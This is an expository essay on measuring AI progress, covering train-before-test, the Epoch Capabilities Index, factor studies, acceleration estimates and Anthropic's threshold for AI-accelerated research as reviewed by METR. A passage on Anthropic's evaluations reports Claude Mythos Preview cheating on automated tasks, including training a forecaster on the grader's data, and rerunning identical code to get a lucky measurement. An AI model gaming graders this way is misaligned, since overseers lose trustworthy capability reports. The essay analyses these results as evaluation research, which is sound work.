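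One group of models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, kept its lead after equal preparation. DeepSeek made them by training smaller models on the output of its much stronger R1. Because their lead remained, they had probably learned something beyond familiarity with the task. The method can therefore distinguish between kinds of reasoning training, at least among small models.

None of these studies shows what would happen with today's leading models. Most developers don't release the weights of their best models, and Zhang and colleagues note that some make fine-tuning difficult. They think the developers should fix this, but evaluators have to test models before that happens. Many newer benchmarks also have no training set.

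Equal preparation is harder to arrange for agents. Majority voting doesn't suit programming, because two correct programs can look completely different, and Wang and Heckel did not test agents. The large but narrow gains of the models trained for SWE-bench suggest that unequal preparation may matter even more for agents. Preparing them equally would require giving every model the same practice with the same tools, and running an agent through thousands of long tasks is expensive.

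The amount of computing required is a problem even for simple tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors used about 10,000 hours on H100 chips to fine-tune the 56 models, compared with 400 hours for the tests themselves. In Wang and Heckel's example, an evaluation took 32 times as much computing with conventional fine-tuning and 6.6 times as much with their own method.

Equal preparation also helps little when models are close to a perfect score. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA and many other text-based reasoning benchmarks as clearly saturated. Evaluators comparing the best models therefore need a harder test, and may have to create training data for it.

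### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both main studies of equal preparation, has a broader theory of what benchmarks are good for. His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reviews the usual criticisms, including that researchers build models to exploit quirks in the data. In a short essay of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the criticisms but points out that the field has still made progress by competing on benchmarks. His explanation is that rankings often carry over from one dataset to another, even when the scores do not.

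His best evidence comes from image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, also tended to do better on other image datasets, although their accuracy varied between datasets. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main models of that period on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

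Those models were equally prepared by design, since each learned from the same training set before taking the test. Language models lost that equal preparation when developers began training them on different, often secret, collections of text. Train-before-test restores it, which may be why the rankings agree better afterwards. Hardt also acknowledges that the stability of the ImageNet period doesn't extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

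Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, offer what amounts to a reply, though they don't present it as one. They argue that a benchmark alone can support only claims about how models perform, and compare with each other, on that particular problem. Even this requires that the test items be independent of the models, come from the same population and be numerous enough. Any wider claim needs further assumptions, which they write as

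M(F) ∧ A → I.

M(F) stands for the measured performance of a set of models F, A for the assumptions, and I for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". For example, ImageNet results show progress in image classification generally only if ImageNet's photographs represent that task well and other reasonable tests of the task give similar results.

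By this standard, agreement between 24 benchmarks is useful evidence, but mainly about tasks like those in the benchmarks, most of which are multiple-choice. A stable ranking can also be the wrong one for a particular decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss weather forecasting, where policymakers need scores that reflect the consequences of acting on a forecast. The model with the smallest average error might be a worse choice for a coastal city if it predicts storms less accurately.

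Hardt makes a good case for using rankings to compare methods, where researchers only need to know which one works better. But a ranking doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a job, or capable enough to be dangerous. Three models can rank in the same order whether the best solves 5% of the tasks or 95%. Safety policies need absolute scores because capability thresholds depend on the level of performance.

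## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one score from many benchmarks

A ranking doesn't show how far apart two models are, and a benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by combining results from many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into a single score for each model. Training for one benchmark should have little effect on that score, but training for all of them could raise it just as a gain in general ability would.

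### Putting sparse results on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, treat each benchmark as if it were a single test item and fit the two-parameter IRT curve to its average score:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. They correspond to θ, b and a in the formula for single items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same improvement takes about 13 points.

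Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five of the possible results were missing. They searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The missing results matter less because two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with both.

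In the example below, models X and Y share no benchmark, but model Z has taken both. Both slopes are 1.

| Model | Benchmark P | Benchmark Q |
|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | – |
| Y | – | 73% |
| Z | 50% | 27% |

A model that scores 50% on a benchmark has a capability equal to the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 73% means its capability is one unit higher, and 27% means it is one unit lower. If P's difficulty is 0, X's capability is 1 and Z's is 0. Z is one unit below Q, so Q's difficulty is 1. Y is one unit above Q, so Y's capability is 2. X and Y both scored 73%, but Y did so on a harder benchmark, so it is the more capable model.

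The link can also spread errors. If Z's developer had trained it for P, raising its P score from 50% to 73% without changing its Q score, Q would appear to be two units harder than P. Y's capability would then be estimated at 3, and its lead over X would double even though neither model had changed. In the real data, many models connect the benchmarks, which reduces the effect of any one model.

The equation doesn't determine the zero point or the size of a unit. The predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are doubled and every slope is halved. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Z and Y were those two models, one unit would equal 10 ECI points and X would score 140.

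Epoch AI has also replaced the original fitting method with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The two anchor models have no uncertainty by definition, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them.

### How much one number captures

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions of Ho and colleagues explained an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores. Their capability estimates also predicted a measure from outside the index, the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual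 benchmarks.

The choice of benchmarks seems to have a modest effect on how models rank overall. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses an index built from a different set of benchmarks, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the ECI across 118 model versions. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. That small difference is weak evidence that abilities such as mathematics and coding are separate.

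Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounts for about half of the variation between models. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the benchmarks that contribute most. Compared with components from random data of the same shape, the second component was only borderline significant and the later ones looked like noise.

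The second component has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual physics and FrontierMath Tier 4. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models are all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest-scoring are all OpenAI's.

The first component may look stronger than it is for two reasons. The analyst filled in missing scores using the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more alike. The data also include few specialised systems. Ho and colleagues left out agent systems built for SWE-bench Verified because few of them have results on other benchmarks. That is sensible for tracking general progress, but it removes the cases most likely to show that a system can be good at one task without being good at others.

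The difference between Claude and other models has lasted, which makes it less likely to be noise. To examine it, Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, keeping the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimating each model's capability from its scores in one domain (*Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general ECI predicts, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are within one point of their general score in mathematics. Both domain indices are scaled to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether coding has improved faster than mathematics.

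### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which one component would dominate. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. The scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers therefore work on all of them.

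The history of AI has examples of both. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on training environments for particular industries also suggests a contingent world, but they might spend that money even if the training transferred widely.

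The correlations between benchmarks can't settle the matter, partly because the models come from different years. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers improve both every year, and release date explains 75% of the variation between models in each. Their correlation will be 0.75, close to the median that Epoch AI found between benchmarks.

### Correlations without a common cause

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence as the explanation. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without one.

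In Thomson's sampling theory, the mind has a very large number of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on some of them. If test i draws on a random share pᵢ and test j on a random share pⱼ, they have a share pᵢpⱼ in common. When every small ability counts equally, the correlation between the tests is

pᵢpⱼ / √(pᵢpⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ.

A one-factor model gives exactly this correlation for two tests with loadings of √pᵢ and √pⱼ. Tests that draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the small abilities would therefore appear to have loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 on a general factor, the same as benchmarks A to D in the first worked example. Benchmarks could overlap in this way too, since fixing a bug and solving a long mathematics problem both require a model to follow instructions, keep track of intermediate results and notice mistakes.

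Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent but help each other grow. Once two abilities have stopped growing, a simple version of the model gives

x₁ = K₁ + mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + mx₁.

Here K is the level an ability would reach alone, and m is how much each ability contributes to the other. If K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance across people, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 2m/(1 + m²). With m = 0.5 it is 0.8, even though no third ability influences both. A language model's abilities might become correlated in the same way if better reading helped it learn more mathematics from text, and mathematics helped it follow technical writing.

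Both theories imply that training one ability can improve performance on other tasks, so neither describes a purely contingent world. But neither implies, as the deep view does, that training any ability will raise all the others in fixed proportions. The truth for AI models may well lie between the contingent and deep views.

### Training for every benchmark at once

In the first worked example, task-specific training for all four benchmarks could have produced the same scores as a general gain. That happens whenever training raises each test's intercept in proportion to its loading. If ability changes by Δθ and the intercept of test j rises by kλⱼ, where λⱼ is the loading, then, ignoring random error,

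gain on test j = λⱼΔθ + kλⱼ = λⱼ(Δθ + k).

The scores depend only on the sum Δθ + k, so the method of correlated vectors would find a perfect correlation between gains and loadings whether the gains came from Δθ or from k.

The same holds for the ECI. If training makes every benchmark k units easier for one model, its predicted score becomes

σ(α_b(C − (D_b − k))) = σ(α_b((C + k) − D_b)),

which is the score of an untrained model with k more units of capability.

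Task-specific training is easier to detect when it helps a model on some benchmarks much more than on others. Suppose a model is evaluated on ten equally weighted benchmarks, and training makes two of them 10 ECI points easier for it. Its ECI rises by about 2 points, and its scores on those two benchmarks are clearly higher than the index predicts. If training instead makes all ten between 8 and 12 points easier, its ECI rises by about 10 points and its scores all stay close to what the index predicts. A developer that monitors many benchmarks and adds training wherever its model falls behind could come close to this second case without intending to game the index.

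Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers can optimise for benchmarks and that the index may then overestimate some models. Ho and colleagues tested for this by estimating capabilities separately from two groups of recent benchmarks: those on which a major developer had publicly reported a score and those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two or three months of progress at the frontier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

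The test is a useful check on selective training, but it would miss task-specific training that every model has had, because that only makes the benchmarks look easier. Whether a developer has published a score is only a rough sign of what it trained for, since it may train its models on office tasks for commercial reasons and never report a result on an office benchmark.

### Factor studies of language models

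Researchers have also looked for separate abilities in larger sets of models. Kearns reviews three earlier studies with different results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, though their factor model fit the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Ruan and colleagues used three principal components for 77 models, and the first explained about 80% of the variation.

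Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in such studies was really a measure of model size. The thesis tests this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose problems include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, a language model's size influences several latent capabilities, and its scores depend on these capabilities and on errors specific to each task. Kearns also uses a logistic curve instead of a straight line.

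An ordinary linear factor model produced one factor that explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size.

The results don't support that conclusion well. Kearns also fitted a version with the logistic curve but without model size, and its three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. Switching to the logistic curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. After Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size doesn't fully explain why scores rise together.

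A factor can also be related to model size and still be a real ability. Older children do better than younger ones on most mental tests, and their reasoning ability is still real. Similarly, larger models may score higher because they are generally more capable.

Kearns then tested how well each approach predicts results on new tasks. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns derived the factors from the other 18, fitted a regression to the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and used it to predict the highest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for a method based on principal components, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods predict much better than size alone, which suggests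 that scores contain information about ability that size does not. The test can't show that several factors are better than one.

### Whether progress has accelerated

Researchers can use an index that covers several years of models to check whether progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as fast. But their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none.

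Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has stronger evidence. It uses four measures of capability to compare how well several possible trends predict later results. Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, a separate straight line for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, described the data best. That line was two to three times as steep as the one for other models. On the ECI, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6.

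The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The WeirdML result could therefore be evidence that the gain is partly specific to those fields. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models from before the change, so this measure could easily have missed a real acceleration.

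The benchmarks in the index have also changed. More than half of those that Ho and colleagues used date from April 2024 or later. If newer benchmarks reward long chains of reasoning more than older ones did, the ECI has come to favour reasoning models, and some of the acceleration would come from that shift. Recalculating the trend with a fixed mix of subjects would help show how much of it does.

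### What one ECI point is worth

Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A scale on which equal differences represent equal amounts, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, is called an interval scale. Claims about the speed of progress depend on this property, because acceleration means larger gains in equal periods.

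The equal intervals come from the logistic curve, not from the scores themselves. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation against 86.4% for the logistic curve. The table shows what each curve implies for four successive models on one benchmark, with the first step set to one unit.

| Model | Score | Capability, logistic curve | Capability, straight line |
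|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 73% | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 88% | 2 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 95% | 3 | 2.0 |

The same scores imply steady progress with the logistic curve and slowing progress with the straight line. Overlapping benchmarks limit this problem, because a model near the top of one benchmark is often in the middle of a harder one. They remove it only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its difficulty and slope. If each benchmark can have its own curve, researchers can stretch or compress any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to match, without changing the predicted scores. The data then determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

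The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar objection to intelligence tests, arguing that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities without testing the assumption. The index is still useful for ranking models by capability and predicting their scores on particular benchmarks, because stretching the scale changes neither. But a claim that progress has doubled in speed depends on how the scale is spaced. Compressing the scale above the level of the first reasoning models could give the two trends the same slope without changing any model's rank.

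Relating the index to an outside quantity only partly helps in judging the size of a gain. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, according to the *FAQ*. A rise from one hour to two would therefore add about the same number of points as a rise from 16 hours to 32, but the second rise is worth far more to a company that wants to hand over whole working days. The ECI can't determine which gain is larger because that depends on the intended use.

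### Evidence that could separate the two worlds

Epoch AI proposes finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what is new to a model, as with ARC-AGI. Well-known benchmarks are also a biased sample, because benchmarks tend to attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. A new test is also uninformative if every model fails it, as the leading models did on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch.

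Comparing models with similar ECI scores and release dates but different training would be more informative than correlating scores across several years of models. Those models should do about equally well on the unusual task in the deep world, while in the contingent world their results should depend on whether their training included similar tasks.

An experiment with known training mixes would give a more direct answer. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained model further, each in a different subject, and then test every copy in all the subjects. The table shows invented gains in mathematics, coding and biology, in that order.

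| Extra training in | Gains in the deep world | Gains in the contingent world |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8, 7, 5 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Coding | 8, 7, 5 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Biology | 4, 3.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 10 |

In the deep world, training on some subjects may improve general ability more than training on others, but the gains across subjects always have the same proportions. In this example, training on biology is half as effective as training on either of the other two subjects. In the contingent world, only the trained subject improves. Under mutualism or the sampling theory, the trained subject would improve most and related ones would improve somewhat.

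Existing training studies contain parts of this table. Most of the small models trained for SWE-bench got worse at other coding tasks, which fits the contingent pattern. In the Tmax project, however, command-line training also raised scores on competition mathematics. These studies used different models and training methods, so their results can't simply be combined. Transfer may also increase with model size, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes before applying the result to the leading models.

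## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI to help judge whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. Its safety policy sets a capability threshold intended to catch the start of a feedback loop in which each model helps build a more capable successor. Anthropic's judgment depends partly on how fast the index is rising, so anything that distorts the size of a gain can distort that judgment.

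### What counts as a doubling

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, the company can reach the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects aggregate AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. It compares the new rate both with what it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has sustained, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
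- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress, at the previous rate, in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in the efficiency of algorithms, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Because these gains multiply, a doubled rate would appear as a line twice as steep only on an index that rises by the same amount each time this combined measure grows by the same factor. The spacing of the ECI comes from an assumed curve, so it may not have this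 property.

A narrow trained skill would count under the policy if it made AI progress twice as fast, because the acceleration doesn't have to come from a generally capable model. But much of the public evidence of a doubling comes from benchmark scores, which task-specific training can raise without a comparable gain on other tasks.

Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and search them for security threats, test its models' alignment systematically, carry out ambitious security projects, and submit its risk reports to outside review.

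### The slope ratio in April 2026

Anthropic applied an earlier version of this threshold to Claude Mythos Preview in the model's April 2026 system card. Anthropic's index, now usually called the AECI, uses the same item response method as Epoch AI's index but adds internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the public index.

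To look for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of successive models. If C(t) is capability at time t and T is the breakpoint where the lines meet, then

C(t) = C₀ + s₁t before T, and C(t) = C₀ + s₁T + s₂(t − T) after it.

The slope ratio is s₂/s₁. A ratio of 2 means that the index rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before.

The choice of breakpoint can make a large difference. Suppose five models, released at six-month intervals, score 100, 105, 110, 115 and 130. For simplicity, the lines below run through the first score, the score at the breakpoint and the last score, and their slopes are in points per month.

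| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 1.7 |
| Month 12 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| Month 18 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 3.0 |

Only the last model departs from the old trend. With a late breakpoint, its whole jump falls within six months, while an early one spreads the jump over a longer period. Anthropic's real estimates varied even more, from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint. Progress had clearly sped up on this measure, but whether it had doubled depended on that choice.

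Anthropic also had doubts about its choice of benchmarks. A developer tends to write internal tests for the abilities it is trying to improve, so an index made mostly of such tests could rise faster than one built from tasks chosen for other reasons. If most tests are saturated, the newest model's score also depends heavily on the few that are still hard enough to challenge it.

### Why Anthropic judged the threshold not crossed

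Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview was above the previous trend but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, partly because it could attribute the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It used the slope ratio as a rule-out measure. A steady trend would have been good evidence against AI-driven acceleration, while a steeper one was only a reason to investigate further.

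Anthropic's main reason, however, was that its staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model finished optimizing a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement. In another, the user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after asking twice for a fact-check. Anthropic acknowledged that this judgment was qualitative, and that its basis was hard to convey because the model did so well on tasks defined clearly enough to serve as formal tests.

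Anthropic also argued that faster work doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. If other inputs stay the same and each discovery takes more effort than the last, doubling the rate of progress would require far more than doubling researchers' productivity.

Anthropic thought it unlikely by default that the model would accelerate research through narrow skills alone, without being able to replace most researchers. Large amounts of talent and computing power already go into improving models, so narrow skills would have to be extreme, and repeatedly useful in core areas, to double the pace of research. Anthropic expected to notice such skills without a formal measurement.

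Anthropic had a set of automated research tasks meant to rule out dangerous ability, since a model that failed them was unlikely to accelerate research. These tests could no longer help much, because Mythos Preview beat the thresholds for top human performance on almost all of them, and passing them doesn't show that a model can do research. In one task, it made a piece of low-level code 399 times faster, above the 300-times threshold Anthropic set to represent about 40 hours of expert work. The model also found two new ways to cheat, in one case training a forecasting model on the data the grader used to score it. Anthropic excluded the affected trials from its final scores.

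The other formal evidence was a survey of 18 staff members. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. With so few respondents, a 95% confidence interval for the share of staff who thought it already could runs from about 0.1% to 27%. The survey measured only opinions, and Anthropic suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with respondents.

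For outside readers, the claim about attribution is the weakest part of the case because they can't see what produced the gains. The argument about narrow skills, which bears most directly on what task-specific training can achieve, was a prediction. It would fail if developers could train models to do most of the work that limits AI research.

### If training had targeted the benchmarks

When training makes every benchmark in an index k units easier for a model, the model's capability estimate rises by k. The effect on the slope ratio depends on how k changes from one model to the next. If every model gets the same boost, all the scores are too high but the slope is correct.

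The table gives hypothetical gains in points per year. In the second case, true ability improves at a constant rate while the developer targets the benchmarks more heavily each year. In the third, true ability improves twice as fast.

| Case | Ability, before and after | Targeting, before and after | Index, before and after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 12, 12 | 3, 3 | 15, 15 | 1.0 |
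| Targeting speeds up | 12, 12 | 3, 15 | 15, 27 | 1.8 |
| Ability speeds up | 12, 24 | 3, 3 | 15, 27 | 1.8 |

No analysis of the overall index can separate the last two cases. Steady targeting hides some of the real acceleration, so a true ratio of 2.0 is measured as 1.8. Increasing the targeting can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. For a rule-out measure, a false acceleration is the safer error because it leads to an unnecessary investigation rather than a missed warning.

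Anthropic could distinguish task-specific training from transferable capability better than outsiders could. It knows which benchmarks its teams consulted when they chose training data, so it could calculate one slope ratio for those benchmarks and another for the rest. Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison between benchmarks that developers had reported and those they had not. A ratio near 1.8 in both groups would be evidence for a real gain, though near transfer could also raise scores on untargeted tests that closely resemble the targeted ones. Fresh questions of the same kind would detect memorized answers but not practised skills. Differential item functioning would be hard to detect because Anthropic has few models on each side of the break.

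A more demanding check would be to prepare the models equally. Anthropic could give its older models the kinds of training tasks that it added later, then fit the lines again. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did something similar with small open models, the newer models' lead on MMLU disappeared. Anthropic's result would be harder to interpret, because months of reinforcement learning on difficult programming tasks might teach an old model real skills, and those could be the same skills that speed up research.

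### How the judgment changed

In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, that dealt with automated research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the published evidence inadequate. It criticized the staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

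METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before being able to fully automate it. The Mythos Preview card dismissed this possibility as unlikely. A developer that asks only whether a model can replace researchers will miss a model that can't but still lets them work much faster.

By August, Anthropic's public position had changed. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),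 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published that review on November 5 together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the larger study, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

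The AECI gave a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. Because of the problem with the ECI's spacing, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

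METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. At a ratio of 1.9, the increase is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so the condition would be met even if the true share were considerably lower than 80%.

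Outsiders can check little of this. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. By then, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

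The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so Anthropic can declare the threshold met before it has measured a doubling. If a company waited until a doubling was certain, the feedback loop might already be well under way, especially if the company first wanted to see the new pace hold for several models. However, an expectation is harder for outsiders to test than a measurement.

### A jump, a steeper trend or a late start

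Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the view that Mythos Preview was a single large step, after which progress returned to its old pace, is defensible only if one looks just at the models Anthropic has released. The unreleased models in METR's chart continue the steeper trend. Those models also helped raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 in a recent Anthropic system card to 1.9.

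The two explanations can be combined. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and found that this matched the data quite well. With so few models, choosing between a ratio of 1.63 with a jump and 1.9 without one is partly subjective. Under the first description, the pace of progress has increased but not doubled.

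Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores began to rise faster when each company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the leading ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that nearly all of this change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise faster until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents available then weren't good enough.

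METR's numbers partly support this. The ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two interpretations: Anthropic's earlier scores had been understated, or Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Brinsa adds that a relatively slow period before late 2025 may exaggerate Anthropic's later increase. The policy tries to guard against this by using the fastest sustained rate as one of its baselines, but it counts only rates that Anthropic itself has observed.

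If a late start were the whole explanation, much of the acceleration would come from reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answers, and it would not require AI to help with the research. METR's account partly fits this, since METR judged that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. Reinforcement learning might have started the faster trend, and AI assistance might now sustain it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but readers can't examine its grounds for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

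### Time horizons and training on similar tasks

METR's time horizon is a second measure of progress, based on how long tasks take people. It comes from a curve much like the one in item response theory:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

P is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. With β = 1, P is 27% for a task twice as long as h.

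If a developer trains a model on tasks like METR's, the model will do better on them than its general ability would predict. Suppose the training makes every task one unit easier, the same shift that raised success from 50% to 73% in the earlier example of differential item functioning. With β = 1, that adds 1 to log₂ h, so the estimated horizon doubles. In METR's earlier results, the leading models' horizon doubled every four months, so a modest amount of training on similar tasks could be mistaken for four months of progress.

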